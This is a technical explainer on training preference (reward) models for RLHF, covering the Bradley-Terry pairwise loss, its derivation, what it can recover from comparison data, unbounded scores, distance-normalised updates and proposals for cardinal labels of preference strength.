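# Training objectives for preference models: alternatives to the pairwise preference loss

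## What is a preference model and how is it trained?

A preference model is a machine learning model that predicts which of two AI answers people would prefer. It usually takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number as the answer's score. Given two answers to the same prompt, it predicts that people will prefer the one with the higher score. Developers use these scores to train language models on qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful. Many papers call it a reward model because its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn more reward.

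Most developers train preference models with the same loss function, a formula that measures how bad a prediction is and that training minimizes. An annotator, usually a person but sometimes an AI model, labels which of two answers is better, and that label is the only feedback this *pairwise loss* uses. It ignores how much better the preferred answer was and who the annotator was. Researchers have proposed many replacements that would use some of this information.

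### The training pipeline

The preference model is one part of a longer training procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives the best-known description of RLHF. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The later training used comparisons between answers.

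Each comparison starts with the language model generating two or more answers to one prompt. The model picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ. An annotator then judges which is better. InstructGPT's annotators, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine answers at a time to save effort. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

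Other teams show two answers and offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales. He notes that teams that collect such grades, including Anthropic early on, have reduced them to a winner and a loser before training. If both answers are wrong, the annotator can still pick the less wrong one, and the model can still learn from that choice.

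Next, developers fit the preference model to the labels. They start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. InstructGPT's preference model had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion, partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. Developers also have to guard against overfitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the model overfit in a single pass through the data, because pairs from one ranking share the same answers. They fixed this by averaging all the pairs from a prompt into one update. Developers still most commonly stop after one pass, according to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the textbook.

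The last step trains the language model itself, which in this role has the name *policy*. The policy answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, the *reference policy*, acts as an anchor. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with score $r(x,y)$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

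$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where both averages run over prompts and the policy's own answers. The second term is the *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy (the second average is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy would costs $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The reason for the charge is that the preference model has only learned from answers of a certain kind. A policy with no anchor can drift towards strange answers that score well and that no annotator would like. Developers can then repeat the whole cycle, with fresh comparisons between answers from the improved policy.

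### From a noisy choice to a loss function

Annotators often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, the annotators who labeled the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A rule that links scores to labels therefore has to be probabilistic.

Suppose that answer A has a fixed hidden value $r_A$ and answer B a fixed hidden value $r_B$. At the moment of judgement the annotator has only a noisy impression of each, $r_A+\varepsilon_A$ and $r_B+\varepsilon_B$, and picks whichever impression is higher. Then

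$$P(A \succ B)=P(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A < r_A-r_B).$$

What remains is to choose a distribution for the noise. Let the two noise terms be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose chance of falling below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $d$ for the score difference $r_A-r_B$. Averaging over the possible values $t$ of $\varepsilon_A$, and then substituting $v=e^{-t}$, gives

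$$P(A \succ B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\,e^{-e^{-t}}\,e^{-e^{-(t+d)}}\,dt=\int_0^\infty e^{-v(1+e^{-d})}\,dv=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}=\sigma(d).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two values are equal. The *Bradley-Terry model* is the assumption that preferences follow this rule. If the noise is normally distributed instead, the rule becomes $P(A \succ B)=\Phi\big(d/(s\sqrt2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $s$ is the spread of the noise. This is the older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. With suitable scaling, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

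*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the sigmoid this way, as a consequence of Gumbel noise. This derivation motivates the sigmoid, but using it doesn't require believing that annotators' errors follow a Gumbel distribution. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews several other derivations and adds one that defines a measure of a model's simplicity and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the simplest under plausible constraints.

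Training then chooses the preference model's parameters so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising minus the logarithm of each label's predicted probability. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the pairwise loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If a preference model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$. If the annotator does, the loss is $-\log 0.82=0.20$. If the annotator prefers the other answer, which the model gave a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probabilities and losses, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them.

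How hard each pair pulls on the model depends on the slope of the loss. If $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, the derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta}=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The gradient of the loss has the same magnitude for both scores, equal to the probability the model had assigned to the loser being preferred.

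| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Force of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the pair contributes almost no gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining". The gradient grows toward its maximum as the model disagrees more strongly with the label, so an easy pair that the annotator mislabeled has nearly the largest gradient possible. The paper's claim that the largest gradients come from pairs with similar scores therefore holds only among pairs that the model already ranks as the annotator did.

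### Where the loss came from and who uses it

The idea of recovering a scale from comparisons is about a century old. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. He proposed that each specimen triggers a reaction in the observer, a "discriminal process", that varies from one occasion to the next. How often one specimen beats another then shows how far apart they lie on the scale. In 1952, Bradley and Terry published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model. They gave each item a positive strength $p$ and set the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Substituting $p=e^r$ turns this into the sigmoid of the score difference $r_i-r_j$. Bradley's later review of the field, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas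 of application.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the model into modern reinforcement learning. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and said which clip showed better behaviour. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

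Their loss had two features that today's standard loss lacks. Annotators could call two clips equally good, in which case the loss counted half a win for each. The loss also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.05$. This caps the loss on any one label at $-\log 0.05\approx 3.0$, so a mistaken label on an easy pair has much less effect on training. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT five years later has neither feature. In between, Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 had applied the method to language models, for continuing text in a given style and for summarising.

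The pairwise loss remains in wide use. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a December 2025 report from NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues used it to train a 72-billion-parameter preference model in one pass over 82,000 pairs. Some of the pairs had grades from −3 to 3. The team dropped the ties and reduced the other grades to wins and losses, so a pair marked "much better" counted the same as one with a slight edge. They also set the KL penalty to zero, so not every pipeline uses one. Training on the preference model's scores raised one 8-billion-parameter policy from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. The same policy fell from 70.8 to 50.1 on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys exact instructions. The team attributed the drop partly to the preference model, which rewarded qualities that can conflict with strict obedience.

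*CodeScaler* (2026) also applies the loss to a model that scores computer code, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) treats it as part of the standard method. However, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, cites several studies in which preference models that write out their reasoning generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) replaces the 72-billion-parameter scorer with a model that writes out its reasoning and reads both answers together.

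Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It applies the same pairwise loss directly to the policy, without a separate preference model. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference policy's.

### The complaint about relative scores

Nothing in this procedure ties a score to anything outside the comparisons. Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized this in *The implicit dynamics of optimizing costs vs. rewards vs. preferences*, a March 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects. He wrote that preference models are "entirely relative" and are grounded only by their earlier general language training. In his view, pairwise training "leaves a lot unaddressed", some of which may be impossible to fix. An engineering cost, such as distance or energy, has a definite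 value in a given situation, but a person's preference shifts with mood, habit and familiarity, none of which the preference model receives as input. His later teaching material, *Lecture 8*, attributes many of the biases in RLHF to treating preferences as if they were rewards.

Lambert's post reports no experiment, but there are recent examples of relative scores in practice. In *Rufus-Air*, a training report from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one openly available preference model on three public datasets of human comparisons. Within each dataset, chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones by 4 to 7 points on average. Across datasets, however, the rejected answers in Arena Human Preference, which contains long answers from recent chatbots, averaged 12.08, while the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of short replies, averaged −4.23. The rejected answers in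 the newer set may really be better than the chosen ones in the older set, but we can't tell from the scores because, as Chang and colleagues warn, they "carry no shared zero across datasets".

Differences between scores may not reflect differences in quality, a problem Thurstone had already noticed. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he imagined three handwriting specimens, with the better ones producing more variable impressions. The gap in excellence between the second and third is 1.5 times the gap between the first and second, but observers pick the better specimen 71% of the time in both cases, so someone who saw only the choices would call the gaps equal.

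Relative scores can still do useful work. Chang and colleagues trained their policy on exactly these scores, and its win rate on a set of hard prompts, with another AI model as the judge, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. Whether a different objective would have done better is harder to say, and it depends on several questions:

- What do the scores converge to when a preference model fits its comparisons well, and what do the data leave undetermined?
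- Can choices between answers ever reveal how much better one is, or does that take another kind of label?
- If annotators do supply grades, how should a loss use them?
- How much of a choice reflects the quality of the answers, and how much reflects the annotator's habits, knowledge and attention?
- When annotators want different things, whose preference does a single score express?
- Does a model judge better when it compares two answers directly, or when it reasons in words first?
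- Does the policy need anything from the preference model beyond the right order?
- What kind of experiment would show that one objective beats another?

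## What does the pairwise loss learn from the data?

Training with the pairwise loss moves the preference model's predicted probabilities towards the rates at which annotators choose each answer. How close they can get depends on whether any set of scores could produce those rates. Even a perfect fit does not determine every feature of the scores.

### The closest fit that scores allow

Most statistical work on the Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a true score, and asks how many comparisons it takes to find it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar drop that assumption and start from the comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$, let $p$ be the share of comparisons that $y$ would win if the supply of data were unlimited. Let $q=\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ be the model's prediction. Answer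 $y$ wins a share $p$ of the time, at a loss of $-\log q$, and loses the rest of the time, at a loss of $-\log(1-q)$. The average loss on this pair is therefore

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term, $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, is the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable it is. No preference model can change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. Averaging over pairs gives the paper's central result:

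$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big],$$

where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If 70% of annotators prefer $y$, for example, a perfect prediction still costs 0.61 on average. A prediction of 90% costs 0.76, and training can remove only the difference.

If some set of scores reproduces every $p$, and the network can express those scores, minimizing the loss recovers the true probabilities given enough data. Often no such scores exist. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ answers have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities but only $n-1$ independent score differences. For nine answers, that is 36 probabilities and 8 differences.

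Suppose that annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 11:9 and then 9:1 imply that A beats C at 11:1, or 92% of the time. The actual figure is 60%, so the model has to compromise. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit is:

| Comparison | True probability | Best fit |
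|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 43% |
| B over C | 90% | 78% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% |

The fitted scores rank B above A, although most annotators prefer A to B, because minimizing the loss makes each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. B collects 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35 wins against its two opponents and A collects 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, so B gets the higher score. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, this ranking matches the Borda count from voting theory. If most of the comparisons were between A and B, A would get the higher score. The scores thus depend on which comparisons developers collect, even if nobody's preferences change.

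*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for an exact fit, which requires the log-odds to sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Here they sum to 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.99, so the preferences fail the test even though they contain no cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Preferences with such a cycle also fail.

### When the fit can be exact

Pukdee and colleagues give a condition in terms of how the data could have arisen. Imagine drawing the winner of each comparison from one distribution, $p_+(y\mid x)$, and the loser independently from another, $p_-(y\mid x)$. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the ratio $p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)$. Each possible result has a probability proportional to the winner's density times the loser's, so the odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $\rho(x,y)/\rho(x,y')$. The logarithm of these odds is the difference between two scores of the form

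$$r(x,y)=\log\rho(x,y).$$

An answer that is three times as common among winners as among losers gets a score of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Conversely, whenever scores can fit the preference probabilities exactly, drawing winners and losers independently from some pair of distributions would produce the same probabilities. The real data don't have to be drawn this way. For instance, developers could compare only answers of similar length, since that affects how often a pair appears but doesn't change the odds within the pair.

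Developers can guarantee the condition by taking winners from a strong language model and losers, independently, from a weak one. But then the score measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write the answer, which may depend as much on the answer's formatting as on its accuracy. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* similarly points out that if annotators consistently prefer familiar formats or concise answers, their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. An exact fit is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure quality.

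Editing can break the condition. Suppose a developer makes B by correcting a wrong figure in C, then records B as the winner. C never beats B in this dataset, so an exact fit requires an infinite gap between their scores. If the data also contain ordinary comparisons of A with B and of A with C, in which each side sometimes wins, fitting those requires finite gaps, and two finite gaps can't add up to an infinite one. Pukdee and colleagues name edited winners as a warning sign, though they ran no experiment on edited data and acknowledge that independence is hard to check in data as complex as text.

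They tested the theorem on synthetic data, where they knew the true scores. One dataset followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the other, they shifted the probabilities around loops of three answers, making A slightly more likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. This shift doesn't change any answer's total wins, so the best-fitting scores stay the same, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the shifted probabilities. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the scores and the mean absolute error in the predicted probabilities, averaged over five runs.

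| Comparisons | Score error, exact fit possible | Score error, exact fit impossible | Probability error, exact fit possible | Probability error, exact fit impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores approached the same target in both cases, but the probabilities did not. At 131,072 comparisons, the error in the probabilities was 0.066 where the condition failed and 0.028 where it held. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but the size of the remaining error depends on how far the researchers shifted the probabilities, so it doesn't measure how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits human preferences.

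### Margin and connectivity

With finite data, accuracy on new comparisons depends on two further quantities. The *margin* is the true score difference between two answers. An estimation error of 0.3 can reverse the ranking of two answers whose scores differ by 0.1, but not of two whose scores differ by 2. *Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons determine score differences on the test comparisons. Two scoring functions disagree on a pair of answers when they give it different score differences. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of average squared disagreement on the training pairs to average squared disagreement on the test pairs, across any two scoring functions the model could learn. If it is near zero, two models can look almost identical in training and still rank test answers differently. For example, a model trained on comparisons about refusing dangerous requests may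 learn little about which of two poems people prefer.

For a model family that contains the true scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\big(|\Delta^*|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda}\qquad\text{for every }k>0.$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true score difference on a test pair, $\lambda$ is the connectivity, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with more data. The first term counts the pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second term bounds the chance of an estimation error of at least $k$.

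To see whether these quantities matter in practice, the team trained linear scoring layers on the frozen internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are weighted towards safety, SHP is based on Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The team tested all the models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another preference model had labelled.

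| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat both safety datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory, and UltraFeedback did best with a large margin and fairly high connectivity. However, UltraFeedback also matched the test set, and four datasets are too few to separate that advantage from the other explanations. The connectivity estimates also look rough. Connectivity is defined to be 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback against its own test set was 0.0009. The margins are those of the trained models because the true margins are unknown. In the team's synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity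 was low but not always good when it was high. Connectivity is therefore probably more useful for spotting a bad dataset than for choosing between two decent ones.

### A free constant for every prompt

The loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant $c(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$ doesn't change it, and the constant can differ between prompts. A dataset with 80,000 prompts therefore leaves at least 80,000 constants undetermined. Fang and colleagues explain that comparisons fix a prompt's scores up to one constant only if they link all the answers together. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the data don't determine whether A is better than C.

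In a trained network, the constant added to each prompt's scores depends on the starting weights and the parameters that all prompts share. These constants may happen to track something real, such as how well the language model handles a topic. But the pairwise loss is the same whatever their values, which is why Chang and colleagues found no shared zero when they compared scores across datasets.

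For a policy the constant is often harmless. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the standard formula for the policy that best trades score against the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt isn't affected either. The trouble starts when developers compare scores across prompts, for example by discarding every prompt whose best answer scores below some threshold.

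Some teams add a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) push the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a preference model for images and text, tested a penalty on the square of the sum of the winner's and loser's scores, then left it out of the default setup. Such penalties set the constant by convention, but add no information about whether the answers to a prompt were all good or all bad.

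### Scores with no finite optimum

If a preference model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores doubles every score difference and lowers the loss on every pair. When each preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the average loss is 0.31. A lead of 2 reduces it to 0.13, a lead of 5 to 0.007 and a lead of 10 to 0.00005. Pairwise accuracy on the training data is 100% throughout. No finite scores minimize the loss, so with enough steps the model's predicted probabilities for the training labels get ever closer to 1.

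Ford proved in 1957, in a theorem that Fang and colleagues restate, that free scores have a finite best fit exactly when, for every way of splitting the answers into two groups, some answer in each group has beaten some answer in the other. One labeled pair per prompt never meets this condition, because the loser never beats the winner. InstructGPT's longer rankings don't meet it either, because the top answer in a ranking wins all its comparisons, so its best-fitting score is infinite.

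*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows that a single label can make a policy always choose one of the worst answers. In its example, three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third only once. The third answer wins that one comparison with probability $1-\sigma(1)=0.27$, and the best fit then scores it infinitely higher than the first. A policy trained to maximize this score without a KL penalty always gives the third answer. The 1,000 comparisons between the first two answers don't help, because they carry no information about the third.

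Large networks share parameters between answers, so one label can't move a score quite so freely. They can still memorise a lot, and developers mostly avoid the problem by stopping early, usually after one pass. Other remedies change the objective:

- Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\alpha$. The gradient then vanishes at $\sigma(\Delta)=1-\alpha$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. With $\alpha=0.1$ the best difference is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.
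- IPO, a relative of DPO, replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, the loss is $(\Delta-1)^2$, so every pair has a target difference of 1.
- Zhu and colleagues move the labels gradually towards the model's own predictions as training proceeds. Pairs that appear often have time to teach the model their true frequency, and a pair that appears once has little effect before its label softens.
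- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the preference model's own loss and proves that the result has a single finite minimum.

This list excludes the random-answer term in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 loss. That term limits the loss on a wrongly labeled pair, but the loss on a correctly ranked pair still falls, ever more slowly, as the difference grows.

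Label smoothing and IPO keep the scores finite by fixing the target difference between them in advance. Both use the same target for a pair that annotators would split 55 to 45 as for one on which they all agree, so the resulting differences give little information about either pair. A finite optimum also does not ensure a better ranking. In tests by Xie, Bai and colleagues, described in the last part of this section, label smoothing lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 70.0% with one base model and from 75.2% to 74.4% with another.

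### One label per pair

The KL result shows that the loss pushes predictions towards $p$, the frequency with which annotators would choose each answer. Most datasets don't record that frequency, because only one annotator compares each pair, once, and the result is stored as a win or a loss. A pair on which 55% of people would agree therefore usually has the same record as one on which 95% would agree.

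*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with the public leaderboards that use the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots. One such leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. A preference dataset with $N$ answers typically has $N/2$ comparisons, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N\log N$. This overstates the shortfall a little, since answers to different prompts don't need to be ranked against each other. But even for two answers to the same prompt, a single label isn't enough to estimate how often people prefer one to the other.

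What makes the method work at all is generalisation. The network represents answers as vectors, and similar vectors get similar scores. Say the data contain 1,000 pairs in which one answer is warmer and the other more concise, and annotators chose the warmer one in 700 of them. If the network represents these pairs alike, the loss is lowest when it predicts 70% for all of them, which takes a score difference of 0.85. The 70% describes a group of pairs that the network treats as similar. If half of the group are really 90% cases and half are 50% cases, the prediction is wrong for every one of them, and the loss can't expose the error until the network learns to tell the two halves apart. A network flexible enough to tell every pair apart has the opposite problem. It can fit each label separately, and the scores grow without limit again. (Whether a frequency, once learned, also shows how *much*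 better an answer is remains a separate question.)

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way converges to the true probabilities as the data grow, provided the true score is a smooth function of a fixed vector representation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the vector's dimension and $s$ measures how smooth the true score is. With $s=4$ and $d=4{,}096$, a thousand times more data would shrink the bound by less than 1%. Preference models evidently learn much faster than that, presumably because language models' representations already capture distinctions that matter to people.

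### Updates that depend on the representation

Because training usually stops after one pass, what the model learns also depends on how strongly each pair moves its parameters. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which depends only on how wrong the prediction was. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) points out that the gradient with respect to the parameters also depends on the distance between the model's representations of the two responses.

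Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the vectors that the language model produces for the winner and the loser, and let the scoring layer be linear, so that $r=w^\top h+b$. Then $\Delta=w^\top(h_w-h_l)$, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla_w L=-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,(h_w-h_l),\qquad \|\nabla_w L\|=(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\|h_w-h_l\|.$$

The length of the gradient is the prediction error, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, times the distance between the two vectors. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to the preferred response in two pairs, one with vectors 10 units apart and the other with vectors 1 unit apart, their gradients have lengths 5 and 0.5. A step of size $\eta$ along the negative gradient changes a pair's own score difference by $\eta(1-\sigma(\Delta))\|h_w-h_l\|^2$, so the score difference changes 100 times as much for the distant pair as for the close one.

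For the rest of the network there is only an upper bound, which assumes that the scores of answers with similar vectors respond similarly to changes in the parameters. Measurements support this assumption fairly well. In one 2-billion-parameter model, the distance between two answers' vectors correlated at 0.93 with the sensitivity of their score difference to all the parameters. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later on.

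Pairs whose answers look almost the same give a weaker training signal. For example, two programs may differ only in one variable name, which makes one of them wrong. On RewardBench, a common test set for preference models, Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances between answers and the weakest gradients in the reasoning category, which includes many such pairs.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by $\mu/\|h_w-h_l\|$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances. The training procedure treats this weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by moving vectors apart just to shrink the weight. In the scoring layer, the update then depends on the prediction error alone, up to the common factor $\mu$. The team trained two small models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets:

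| Base model and data | Average accuracy, pairwise loss | Average accuracy, NormBT | Reasoning, pairwise loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Most of the gain is in reasoning, as the analysis predicts. When the team repeated the comparison with five random seeds and half the data, the reasoning gain was 5.2 points (standard error 2.1) and the average gain was 1.5 points (standard error 0.6). One of the models also improved on three harder benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. Removing the running average lowered average accuracy to 67.8%, well below that of the ordinary loss.

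NormBT also changes the training objective. In the KL result, each pair is weighted by how often it appears, while NormBT gives close pairs more weight. If the scores can't fit all the preferences at once, this leads to a different compromise. The change helps when close pairs contain decisive errors, but hurts when they are near-duplicates that annotators labeled almost at random. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their datasets were fairly clean. When they used the scores to choose among up to 402 answers to a prompt, NormBT picked better ones according to a larger preference model trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection. They did not train a policy on the scores.

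## Can comparisons show how much better one answer is?

The pairwise loss recovers how often annotators prefer one answer to another, given enough data and scores that can fit them. That frequency shows how certain the preference is, which may differ from *preference strength*, or how much better the preferred answer is. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. Nearly all annotators prefer the one without it. In a second pair, one answer contains a dangerous medical mistake that annotators notice, and nearly all of them prefer the other answer. The choice rates match, so the preference model learns the same score difference for both pairs, although the medical mistake matters far more.

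Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use these two cases to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of label. An *ordinal label* gives only an order, such as "A is better than B". They propose *cardinal labels*, which also measure how much better one answer is, so an improvement of 10 is worth twice an improvement of 5.

If a policy could learn the best answer to every prompt, knowing the order of the answers would be enough. But a policy has limited capacity, and the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy, so training may improve some answers at the expense of others. In the paper's example, one policy fixes a critical medical error, a gain of 100, and another makes small improvements on two other prompts, each worth 0.2. The second policy wins on more prompts, but its total gain is only 0.4, compared with 100 for the first.

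The same trade-off can arise within a single prompt, because a policy picks its answers partly at random. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. Knowing the order of the three outcomes isn't enough to decide how much risk to accept.

### The impossibility theorem

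Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole policies. They assume that these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy independence (mixing two policies with the same third policy doesn't change which of them is better). The developer then ranks policies by a total of the form

$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,v(x,y),$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the value of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The theorem concerns methods that see only ordinal labels, each of which names the better of two answers to one prompt. It states that no such method picks the best available policy for every possible preference and every set of available policies.

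The proof uses only two policies and two prompts. The first policy gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. One developer values the gain on prompt 1 at 10 and the gain on prompt 2 at 1, so she prefers the first policy. Another developer values the gains at 1 and 10 respectively, so he prefers the second. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their datasets are identical, however many pairs they label. A method that receives identical data must return the same policy to both developers, and that policy is wrong for one of them.

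To check that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be ordinary failures to generalise, which better labels wouldn't prevent.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their remedy is to ask annotators for their willingness to pay, a standard measure in economics. The annotator sees both answers and states the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If that amount is $m$, the preference model minimises

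$$L=\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)^2.$$

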